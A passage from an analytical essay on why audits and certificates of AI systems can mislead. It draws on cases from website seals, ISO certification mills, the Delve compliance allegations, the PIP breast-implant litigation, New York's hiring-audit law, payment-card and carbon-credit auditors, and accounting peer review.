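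The seal also seems to have become less reliable over time. None of its 28 holders in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 holders in January 2006. The 2006 figure is lower than the 5.4% above because it includes less popular sites. Edelman had to judge the early holders by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. He argues that reputable companies gave the seal its good name, and that others could then profit from it until users noticed. If AI certificates follow this pattern, the hospital will learn little from a good first batch about certificates issued five years later.

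BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly, and its holders did better than average, but with only three failures among 287 sites, the difference was not statistically significant. Its privacy seal had a backlog of applicants and only 631 certificates, and it later closed to new applicants. Edelman thought it closed because so few sites had joined. A strict seal may not survive when companies can choose an easier one and their customers can't tell the two apart.

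### ISO 9001 and the certificate mill

Companies seeking certification to ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, face a similar choice between accredited and unaccredited certifiers, because both can put the standard's number on their certificates.

Some unaccredited certifiers do honest work for clients whose customers never ask about accreditation. But operating without accreditation also suits a certificate mill. Without outside checks, p is close to zero. L is small because the firm has no accreditation to lose, and an owner with a ruined reputation can start again under another name. Cheating then pays even if the mill makes only a few hundred dollars on each certificate.

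This lets a mill charge less than a real audit costs, as some auditors apparently did in Gujarat. It can also sell the client a ready-made quality manual and then certify it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certifiers from advising clients on the systems they certify, but nobody enforces the standard on mills, so they can ignore it.

No one knows the size of this trade, because ISO's annual survey counts only certificates issued under accreditation. Buyers can protect themselves by asking who accredited the certifier and checking that the accreditation body belongs to the worldwide arrangement for mutual recognition. A mill can name a body that sounds official but doesn't belong to it.

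A company that needs one of these certificates only to get past a customer's purchasing department may be happy with a cheap one, and the purchasing department may not look closely. The person most likely to suffer is someone not involved in buying the certificate, such as a patient in the hospital that bought Tarn's model.

### Ali Enterprises

Accreditation makes a false pass less likely but does not prevent it. In August 2012 the Italian certifier RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers fire safety. On 11 September a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

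A Pakistani court later convicted two men of setting the fire. An auditor could not have predicted arson, but checking that workers can escape a fire is a basic part of a safety audit.

RINA was an established company with SA8000 accreditation and many other clients, so it had much more to lose than a certificate mill would. But it relied on a local subcontractor for the inspection. Subcontracting can weaken the incentive to be careful, because the subcontractor saves work by being careless while the certificate carries the certifier's name.

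The auditors may have passed the factory to keep its business, but the case does not prove this. They may instead have been careless or badly trained, or the factory may have unlocked its doors for their visit. Paying auditors differently would address only the motive to keep the factory's business. An unannounced second visit could have helped with all of these problems.

### The allegations against Delve

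The problem now also involves software companies that stand between the auditor and the client. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 reports and for certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard. Two students left MIT in 2023 to build the company, which reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

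In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for a former Delve customer accused the company of faking compliance. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleged that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions and that audit firms signed them without doing independent tests. Delve denies this.

Most of the published evidence comes from a Delve spreadsheet that had been open to the public and contained links to customers' draft reports. Of the 494 SOC 2 reports DeepDelver counted, 493 contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices. Some drafts included the auditor's verdict before the customer had filled in the description of its own company.

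According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type 2 reports, which are supposed to test controls over a period, contained the same tests and results. Each stated that the client had had no security incidents, significant staff changes or departing customers during the period. The same word was missing from the result about security incidents in every report.

DeepDelver also reported asking one of the audit firms for a price and said a director offered a SOC 2 report and ISO/IEC 27001 certification for less than $2,000 in total. DeepDelver did not publish the conversation, so readers can't check this. If the offer was real, the fee probably wouldn't cover two careful audits.

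IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) pointed out that, if the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real testing.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says the company doesn't issue audit reports. According to Delve, customers edit a draft, and independent licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. Delve attributes the similar wording to standard sets of controls and to templates that auditors supply. It describes its pre-filled board minutes and policies as starting points that customers are responsible for correcting.

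Templates can reasonably explain similar descriptions of controls. They explain identical results less well, because it is very unlikely that none of 259 companies had a significant staff change or lost a customer. But drafts aren't evidence of what an auditor did afterwards. DeepDelver compared some drafts with the final reports and found no changes except the auditor's signature. This is probably the best evidence that the auditors added little, although an auditor who tested everything and agreed with the draft would also have left it unchanged.

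Delve was later more apologetic. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. Kaushik said Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet those standards, offering customers free new audits, and halting any automation that interacted with audit workflows. Kaushik also claimed that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen data and used it in a smear campaign.

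The theft claim is about how the evidence got out and who wanted it published, and it does not explain the identical results. Kaushik described the leaked file as Delve's own audit-tracking spreadsheet, so its existence is not in dispute. Removing some audit firms fits poorly with Delve's earlier assurance that its auditors were established firms used across the industry, though it is not an admission that the removed firms rubber-stamped reports.

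The Tech reported that Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, quietly dropped the company. TechCrunch confirmed that Delve had handled the security certifications of Context AI, a start-up that later disclosed a breach (*Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident*). Attackers also break into companies that had good audits, so the breach does not prove that Context AI's audit was bad.

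The leaked files were SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 forms. DeepDelver lists four frameworks that the platform supported, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. The published evidence therefore does not show that any of the disputed documents were AI-management certificates. Delve has a product page for ISO/IEC 42001, though, so it was at least marketing help with that standard.

A platform that recommends auditors changes the size of G, whatever the truth about Delve. Suppose a platform sends an auditor 200 clients a year, and the auditor makes $1,000 on each. Failing one client might cost the auditor $1,000, but a reputation for failing the platform's clients could cost it $200,000 a year. A platform that advertises speed also has a reason to prefer lenient auditors. Delve said its customers could choose their own auditor, but DeepDelver estimated that over 99% of them had recently used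 the same two firms.

### How the accounting profession responded

American accounting firms that produce SOC 2 reports undergo peer review, in which outside accountants examine a sample of each firm's work. In May 2026 the AICPA, the accountants' institute, changed its advice to these reviewers. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes firms that rely too heavily on outside platforms and produce identical reports for different clients, though it does not name Delve.

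The institute warned that reviewing one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm finishes its audits implausibly fast or shows other warning signs, the reviewer may now select about five files from different partners. The reviewer compares them with one another and with the previous year's reports, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If the firm did not follow professional standards in all material respects, the reviewer classes the work as "nonconforming".

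From 1 June the institute's staff planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the lead reviewers early. Subject experts would also recheck some of the reviewers' conclusions.

The new advice mainly raises q in the inequality, because a copied report can look good until someone compares it with another. It affects L less. A firm with nonconforming work is more likely to get a poor peer-review report, and may have to revise its quality system or let an outsider review completed audits, but these consequences are much milder than losing the right to practise.

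The profession could respond within months because it already had standards, reviewers and a list of firms to review. AI auditors who are not accountants have no equivalent. If one such firm gave five developers nearly identical safety audits, no one might be responsible for comparing them.

### The case for letting clients pay

Given these failures, it may seem odd that most schemes still let clients choose and pay their auditors. There are reasonable arguments for it.

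Someone has to pay for the audit, and it seems fairer to charge Tarn than taxpayers. The auditor also needs time with Tarn's engineers and perhaps with unreleased models, and Tarn will probably be more open with a firm it chose and trusts to keep secrets. Finally, an audit firm with a hundred clients would be foolish to risk losing them all to please one.

The cost argument supports making Tarn pay for the audit, but not letting it choose the auditor. A state could charge every developer a levy and pay auditors from the pool. Gujarat's experiment used a central pool, but the researchers raised the money, so it did not test whether companies would accept a levy. The law can also require companies to give auditors access, as Illinois does, but an unwilling company can still answer questions slowly and literally.

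The argument from reputation is the strongest, but the evidence for it is also the most mixed. An auditor has one reputation among the readers of its reports, who want it to find faults, and another among its clients, who may not. Because clients hire the auditor, a reputation for leniency can be worth more. Reputation protects readers only if they find out about bad audits and then reject that auditor's reports. TRUSTe's customers kept renewing even though its seal was a poor guide to which websites were trustworthy.

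Credit ratings are another example. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison of two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The gap between their ratings was wider when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Random assignment has a drawback when competent auditors are scarce. Gujarat's auditors all held the same certification and took the same kinds of measurements, so it mattered little which one a plant got. AI auditors differ much more, so whoever assigns them would first have to decide which firms are good enough to include.

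California's SB 813 allows the company under assessment to pay an independent verification organisation, but the state must consider whether the organisation refuses fees that depend on the result. This discourages bonuses for a pass, but Tarn could still replace an auditor who fails it.

Suppose Tarn pays $300,000 a year and would normally keep the same auditor for three years. An auditor that writes a critical report in the first year could lose $600,000 in later fees, even though no contract links its pay to the result. If a fifth of that is profit, G is $120,000 before counting any work saved. With q and L as in the first example, the state would have to recheck 12% of audits just to make honest auditing as profitable as rubber-stamping.

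A limit on how long an auditor can keep a client would reduce the fees at stake, but Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were passing plants that broke the law. A fixed contract that Tarn could not cancel would probably help more, at least until the final year, when the auditor would start thinking about renewal.

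## How a certificate comes to cover less than its readers think

An auditor can also please Tarn by agreeing to leave the most troublesome parts out of scope, then examining the rest honestly and passing nothing that should fail.

A scope can shrink in five ways:

| What shrinks | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The sites or products | Tarn certifies its customer-service assistant, and the hospital buys its medical model. |
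| The controls | Tarn leaves out the controls on training data because it buys the data from a supplier. |
| The period | The auditor tests Tarn's controls from January to March, and the hospital signs in December. |
| The object | The auditor checks that Tarn has a procedure for testing models but does not test a model. |
| The rule's reach | Tarn decides that the law does not cover its model, so nobody audits it. |

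Companies don't always do this to mislead. Tarn might certify its customer-service assistant first because that team has the best records. The choice becomes scope gaming when Tarn counts on buyers misreading the certificate. Outsiders can rarely tell the difference, and the hospital has the same gap in its knowledge either way.

A change of object is probably the hardest to notice, because the certificate can still name the right product. It can happen in technical audits too. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which over 57% of responsible AI measures examined the model and only 3% examined the full system. The hospital would connect Tarn's model to patient records, so a test of the model alone could miss a fault that gives the model the wrong patient's file.

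### What TÜV Rheinland checked at PIP

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants around the world. It needed a notified body's approval to sell them in the EU, so it hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, TÜV was to assess PIP's quality system for designing, making and inspecting implants, and to examine the file that described the design.

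TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In March 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also certified the design of PIP's silicone implant. The design file named a gel from the American supplier Nusil.

By then PIP had been filling some of its implants with a cheaper gel instead of the approved one for more than a year. It had started doing this in October 2002 to save money. TÜV had therefore certified a design that PIP followed in only some of its implants.

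According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, TÜV assessed the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance and never physically inspected an implant. When an audit was coming, PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel. The company also deleted its purchases of that gel from its computer records.

But PIP did not falsify its records of the approved gel. (Verbruggen and van Leeuwen mention falsified invoices, but the French courts relied on a later criminal investigation, which found no falsification of these records.) The records showed that purchases of the gel fell sharply from 2002 and that PIP bought none in 2004. That year it made about 20,000 of these implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV's auditors acknowledged that they had checked the purchasing department. They had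 access to the evidence, but they would have had to compare purchases with production to notice it.

French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. Hundreds of thousands of women had received its implants. The French health ministry advised those affected to have them removed as a precaution.

TÜV checked PIP's plans for making implants, on days that PIP knew about in advance. PIP did not need to negotiate this narrow scope, because EU law let notified bodies such as TÜV work that way. But a surgeon who saw the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules, could reasonably have assumed that somebody had checked what was inside the implant.

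### What the courts required of the certifier

PIP had no money left, so many women sued TÜV instead. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She claimed €40,000 and argued that TÜV would have discovered the wrong gel if it had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's top court what the directive on medical devices required.

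The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to visit unannounced, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might break the rules, the body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court added that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but it left the conditions for claiming compensation to national law.

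This makes the duty somewhat circular. A certifier has to look hard only after it sees a warning sign, but it is less likely to see one without looking hard. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen think a certifier would be very unlikely to discover a fraud like PIP's through announced inspections alone.

The German court ruled against Schmitt in June 2017. On the facts she had submitted, it could not find that TÜV knew or should have known about the fraud before her operation.

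The French courts took longer to decide. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that in 2015. The Cour de cassation quashed the reversal in 2018 and sent the case to Paris (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). TÜV responded that the fraud had been "undetectable", according to AFP's *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018). The Paris court found TÜV partly liable and rejected many of the claims. TÜV objected that the judgment contradicted both the EU ruling and a recent decision by a court in Versailles, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

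Meanwhile, more than 20,000 women had joined a second French action. This time the Aix court found against TÜV. According to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), TÜV should have checked where PIP's raw materials came from, and comparing gel purchases with output would have revealed an obvious mismatch. The court accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each for anxiety.

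The court turned away another 6,205 women because their documents did not show that they had received the model TÜV had certified. Most of these women had probably never seen the certificate, but its scope determined whether the court would consider their claims.

TÜV appealed, and some of its arguments were reasonable. It said professional standards called for periodic audits and sampling, not a full reconciliation of the accounts. To match gel to implants, an auditor would have had to separate one material from many others and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV also said that until late 2009 PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other manufacturers', so the rupture figures gave no warning.

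In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had breached its duty. PIP had bought no approved gel in a year of heavy production, and the French court accepted this as the warning sign that the EU court had required. TÜV should have responded with an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud because PIP hid the unapproved gel only when it expected auditors. TÜV could also have asked Nusil how much gel it had delivered. The court also held TÜV's French sister company responsible, because it was a subcontractor whose auditors had carried out or joined the audits.

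The French conclusion seems right for 2004. Reconciling the accounts might well have been complicated if PIP had bought slightly too little gel, but it had bought none. A stockpile could have explained this, and the auditors could have asked to see it. The German court probably reached a different result largely because it had only Schmitt's submissions, while the French courts could use the findings of a criminal investigation.

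The Cour de cassation quashed the part of the Aix judgment that ordered compensation as if TÜV's failings had mattered from April 2001, and sent it to an appeal court in Lyon. April 2001 was before the fraud began, and the Aix court had dated the missed warning to November 2004.

An auditor could make a similar comparison at Tarn without much technical knowledge. If Tarn released six models last year and has safety-test records for four, the auditor doesn't need to understand the tests to know that something is wrong.

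### New York lets employers decide whether the law applies

PIP was required to have an audit, but under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, each employer decides whether the law applies to it. The law covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose candidates for jobs or promotion. Every year, they must hire an independent auditor to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

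The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three ways this can happen: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. So an employer that gives the software's score 30% of the weight and an interview 40% doesn't need an audit, but an employer that uses the same software with those weights reversed does.

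Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to measure how many employers complied. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

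It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, but the study can't show this. Wright and colleagues give seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

- The employer does not use such a tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool is outside the law.
- It is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
- It has had an audit and chosen not to publish it.
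- It notifies candidates by email or post.
- It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these are lawful and others are not, but outsiders can't tell them apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nobody knows how many employers the law covers, so nobody can calculate what share of them obey it.

The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, but no one outside the companies could check. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, so the law apparently changed what at least one company did.

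Employers have a financial reason to stay outside the law's scope or to withhold their audit results. A violation costs up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. The law sets no pass mark, but publishing a bad result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, and such a case could cost far more than the fines. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

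### What the published audits left out

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which divides each group's success rate by that of the most successful group. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.9. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected 116 audits for *Auditing the Audits* (2025) and found that 53% contained at least one such ratio. The second figure is higher partly because a single audit can report dozens of ratios and is counted if even one is below 0.8.

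Gerchick and colleagues also found that many audits covered less than a job applicant would expect. The law allows an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer could in theory publish an audit that included no data on its own applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applications, and some of that data was scores from a random-number generator. Some 2024 reports appeared to cover the same period as the previous year's report.

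Missing demographic data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Leaving out even a small number of applicants can matter. In the example above, suppose another 20 applicants had not stated their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's success rate would be 45 out of 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If the tool advanced them all instead, the ratio would rise to 1.08.

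Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave the number of missing applicants. In the worst case for each group, which they considered unlikely, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%. That is still a lot of uncertainty for a document that employers present as evidence of fairness.

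Some companies made much broader claims than their audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not show how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

The city did little to correct this. The New York State Comptroller examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The responsible agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

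The agency also relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of test calls by the Comptroller's staff to the city's hotline never reached it. It has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Better reviews of published audits would still miss employers that had wrongly decided the law did not apply to them. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the law was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

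### Two scope statements for Tarn

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate includes a scope statement, which the company and its certifier agree on. Tarn could have either of these:

- Customer service: "The AI management system for the development, operation and support of Tarn Assist, a customer-service product, at Tarn's Dublin office."
- Training and internal use: "The AI management system for the training, testing and release of Tarn's general-purpose models, and for the use of those models by Tarn's own staff, at all sites."

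The hospital wants to connect Tarn's general-purpose model to its patient records. If the audit was sound, it could infer the following:

| The hospital's question | Customer-service certificate | Training and internal-use certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does Tarn manage the risks of Tarn Assist? | Yes | Only those it deals with in the underlying model |
| Does Tarn manage risks when it trains a model? | Unknown | Yes |
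| Does Tarn control how its staff use unreleased models? | Unknown | Yes |
| Does Tarn run its service for hospitals responsibly? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Does the model give correct medical answers? | Unknown | Unknown |

The customer-service certificate is almost useless to this hospital, though it might help a shop that wanted a chatbot. The other certificate covers the work that could cause the most serious harm, but not the service the hospital would use. Tarn could write "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on its website with either certificate.

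The hospital should also ask for the statement of applicability, in which Tarn lists the standard's controls that it applies and justifies leaving out the others. Two companies with identical scope statements could have excluded different controls.

Real certificates vary a lot. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), issued to the software company Automation Anywhere, has a broad scope, covering all the AI-based automation products the company delivers to customers, including those that use other companies' language models. But it refers to products hosted in cloud systems that Automation Anywhere manages, so a customer that wanted to run the software on its own servers would have to ask whether the certificate applied. The certificate gives the version number and date of the statement of applicability but does not list the excluded controls.

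The small print on that certificate states that it does not imply that any of the company's products, processes or services are certified, even those in scope. It also states that the company may not put the certification mark on its products.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, took a narrower approach and named four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A customer of any other service can see that it wasn't on the list. But the AWS FAQ describes the certification as independent validation that AWS takes proactive steps to manage AI risks, and refers readers to the certificate for the list of services. Someone who read only that description could easily assume that the certification applied to everything AWS sells.

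A public register can leave out a certificate's scope. The text of the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the standard and a date but not the products or activities that the certificate covers. The scope may be adequate, but a buyer would need to see the certificate to find out.

### The case for a narrow scope

A narrow scope can be the more honest choice. Suppose Tarn's auditor has 20 days, which it could spend entirely on one product or divide equally among ten. The certificate for ten products would look more impressive, but the auditor would have much less evidence about each. In a new field, a narrow scope also lets auditors start with the work they can do competently and make a specific claim that others can check.

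Readers don't know how much a certificate covers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement, and argues that buyers need to know what an assessor excluded. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and so has an interest in how the market develops, but following this advice would also make its own certificates look more modest. The advice applies equally to the White House accord, which leaves the scope of its audits open.

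Certifiers could reduce much of this problem by printing the main exclusions on the front of the certificate. Tarn's customer-service certificate might include this sentence: "This certificate does not cover how Tarn trained the underlying model, how Tarn's staff use its models, or whether Tarn Assist gives correct answers." It would take up two lines and prevent the hospital from seriously misunderstanding what the certificate covers.

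A company is unlikely to volunteer a sentence about what its audit excluded while its competitors publish only favorable findings, so the scheme owner would have to require one from everyone. The scheme owner should also decide which subjects the exclusions must address. Otherwise Tarn could list forty trivial exclusions and hide the important one among them, or leave it out. An overall grade, such as an AI Assurance Level, would not replace the stated exclusions, because an auditor can examine one product very thoroughly and never look at the next.

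Printing exclusions on the certificate would have helped PIP's patients only if a surgeon or hospital had read them and asked who was testing the gel. It would not fix New York's missing audits, because an employer that considers itself exempt has no certificate. The city could instead require every employer that uses hiring software to state publicly whether it thinks the law applies, and why. Researchers could then count the employers that claim to be exempt, and the agency could check some of their reasons.

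## Checking the auditors

An auditor can list every exclusion on Tarn's certificate without having done the work the certificate describes. Certification schemes use seven main tools to deal with this, usually several at once.

| Tool | What it can detect | What escapes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File review: an inspector reads the records of a finished audit | Missing tests, copied text, unqualified staff | Results that the auditor invented convincingly |
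| Witnessed audit | Weak interviewing, ignorance of the subject | How the auditor works when nobody is watching |
| Repeat audit by a second team | Wrong results, including invented ones | Faults that both teams miss, or that the client has since fixed |
| Complaint channel | Misconduct that an employee or customer saw | Leniency that suits both the auditor and the client |
| Published league table | Auditors with far worse inspection results than others | Faults that all auditors share |
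| Suspension | Whether an auditor can fix known faults, since it must show this to return | Faults that nobody has found |
| Liability | Failures that harm someone who can sue | Failures that have not yet harmed anyone |

File review is popular because it costs much less than repeating an audit. It works best against careless auditors, who leave gaps in their records. Dishonest auditors can keep tidy records, and a repeat audit is much more likely to expose their dishonesty, as the backchecks did in Gujarat.

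The number of files the inspector opens also matters. If an auditor skips the real work in one audit out of five, an inspector who opens one file at random has a 20% chance of picking a bad one. An inspector who opens five, as SOC 2 peer reviewers may now do when they are suspicious, has a 67% chance of picking at least one. The chance of catching the auditor is lower in both cases, because the inspector also has to recognise the fault.

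League tables of auditors need more audits than AI safety will produce for some years. An auditor that does half its audits badly would still pass three inspections in a row one time in eight, so a clean record with only three clients is weak evidence that it does good work.

Liability is the slowest tool. In the PIP case, France's highest civil court confirmed the certifier's breach of duty 13 years after inspectors discovered the fraud. Lawyers also disagree about how much liability auditors should face. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) describes one camp that would hold auditors liable only for negligence, and another that favours strict liability, which applies even to careful auditors, with limits such as a cap.

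Langenbucher argues that strict liability is unsuitable for AI auditors. This seems right for catastrophes, because a firm would probably refuse the work if it had to pay for a billion-dollar disaster no matter how careful it had been. But negligence is hard to apply, because a court has to compare the auditor with a competent one, and nobody has settled what a competent AI auditor does.

### Payment cards

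The major card companies set up the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to maintain their common rules for protecting card data. Large merchants could prove they followed the rules by hiring a Qualified Security Assessor, a firm that the council had approved. To be approved, a firm had to apply, and its staff had to take the council's training and pass an exam. The council published a version of its entry rules in April 2008 as *Validation Requirements for Qualified Security Assessors (QSA)*.

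Entry rules can keep out unqualified firms, but they can't show how approved firms behave with clients. In November 2008 the PCI Security Standards Council (2008) launched a quality-assurance programme for assessors and for the vendors that scan merchants' networks for weaknesses. Help Net Security's *Quality assurance program for PCI assessment community* reports that the idea came from feedback by the council's member organisations and assessors, who wanted assessors to interpret the rules consistently. The council made participation compulsory.

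The assessors' request for more oversight is unsurprising, because a firm that spends three weeks on an assessment loses business to one that spends three days unless someone penalises the faster firm.

The programme could put a firm on remediation, a period in which it has to correct its faults or lose its approval. The council's *QSA Remediation Statement* bases the programme on eight principles. One is to interpret the standards appropriately for the client's systems, which is sensible. Another, to uphold the best interest of the assessor's client, is more awkward because the assessment is also meant to protect cardholders and banks, and a client may think a quick pass is in its interest.

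The council does not appear to have published how many firms it has put on remediation, so outsiders can't tell whether it was strict with many firms or only a few.

Effective 3 August 2011, the council revoked the approval of one assessor firm, CSO, which had not corrected its faults to the council's satisfaction, according to Dark Reading's *PCI QSA Status Revocation*. This came almost five years after the council's launch and almost three years after the programme began. There may have been earlier revocations that attracted less attention.

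There is also no public measure of whether assessments improved. The number of card thefts would be a poor substitute, because criminals' methods and merchants' systems changed over the same years.

### Carbon credits

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), set up under the Kyoto Protocol, let projects in developing countries earn credits for reducing emissions. Richer countries could count these credits towards their targets. An auditor checked each project's plan before the CDM's Executive Board registered the project, and later checked the claimed reductions before the board issued credits. The board also accredited the auditors.

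The board had an unusual advantage because auditors had to send it their requests for registration and credits. It could compare what they had written at different times.

DNV, a Norwegian company, had checked the plans of close to half of all registered projects when a team from the CDM inspected its Oslo office in early November 2008. The team found five faults, which the CDM Executive Board's *List of non-conformities of DNV* describes. Several concerned competence:

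- DNV had not analysed what expertise its auditors needed in each technical area. It assigned experts by broad industrial sector, so someone who knew wind farms could in principle have ended up on a gas project.
- In a sample of five projects, the team found a lack of evidence that the named experts had contributed to the work. In three cases DNV had no record of how it chose the audit team.
- DNV could not show that anyone had done the technical review for one project, and the person who approved another was not qualified to do so.

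DNV disputed some of this. It questioned whether the competence requirement was clear, and said its procedures did not require it to record how it chose teams. It also said it had sent evidence of technical review after the visit. The board was not persuaded that this resolved the faults, and suspended DNV.

The suspension was fairly mild. Reuters' *UN Suspends Clean Energy Project Auditor* reported that DNV could not file new projects or request credits for its clients, but could keep working on existing contracts. A CDM Executive Board decision with these terms gave the suspended auditor six months to correct its faults, followed by another visit. SWZ Maritime's *DNV’s CDM Accreditation Reinstated* (2009) reported that DNV had been reinstated by February 2009, about three months after its suspension.

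The board deserves some credit for suspending an auditor that so much of the market depended on. A longer suspension would have hurt many project developers that had done nothing wrong, which may be one reason this one was short.

The board next ordered a spot check of the British arm of SGS, after noticing that one of the company's requests was inconsistent with documents it had submitted earlier for the same project. The board did not think the inconsistency had affected the number of credits already issued. But the inspectors found six faults, according to the board's *SGS United Kingdom Ltd. Details of Non-Conformities and Identified Corrective Actions*, and the board suspended SGS in September 2009.

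SGS's internal reviewers had missed problems in their colleagues' draft reports. The company had also approved staff as experts in a technical area mainly because they had taken part in earlier audits, although the rules required working experience. An AI audit firm could easily make the same mistake, because people with audit experience will be easier to find than people who have built or tested frontier models.

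SGS agreed to require its experts to have experience outside auditing, reassess the competence of all its staff and set objective criteria for judging their performance. The board would not lift the suspension until inspectors had confirmed the changes on site. The CDM Accreditation Panel, which advised the board, worked on a standard defining the knowledge and skills auditors needed and how to test them.

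These changes were useful, but they don't show that later audits were more accurate. The best test would have been to repeat audits at a sample of projects before and after the suspensions, but the inspectors only examined records at the companies' offices. SGS had similar faults about ten months after the board suspended DNV, so one suspension apparently wasn't enough to make DNV's largest competitors fix their own procedures.

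### Company accounts before 2002

American accounting firms have much more experience of being checked. After scandals in the 1970s, firms that audited listed companies had to join a programme run by the AICPA, the accountants' institute. Under the programme, another accountant reviewed each firm every three years. The reviewers interviewed staff, read a sample of working papers and published an opinion on the firm's quality controls.

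A firm could choose its reviewer. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, collected 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003 and found that other individual firms had done 914 of them. The institute did not let a firm review its own reviewer, and Hilary and Lennox found no cases of this. Critics still thought the system was too cosy.

The opinions were more informative than the critics expected. In the year after a clean opinion, firms gained 3.5% more clients on average, while firms with one of the two worst grades lost 6.8%. This pattern did not appear in the year before the opinions came out, which suggests that clients learned something new from them.

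But audit firms also tried to avoid strict reviewers. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that a firm was more likely to switch reviewers after a bad opinion. Reviewers therefore risked losing business if they were strict, as auditors do when their clients can replace them.

The most damaging case was Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. Deloitte reviewed Andersen as Enron was collapsing and found "reasonable assurance" that its quality controls met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*. Andersen had asked for extra scrutiny because of Enron, and soon after the review it admitted shredding Enron documents. Peer review could apparently identify many weak firms and still miss a disastrous failure at a large, well-organised one.

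### The PCAOB

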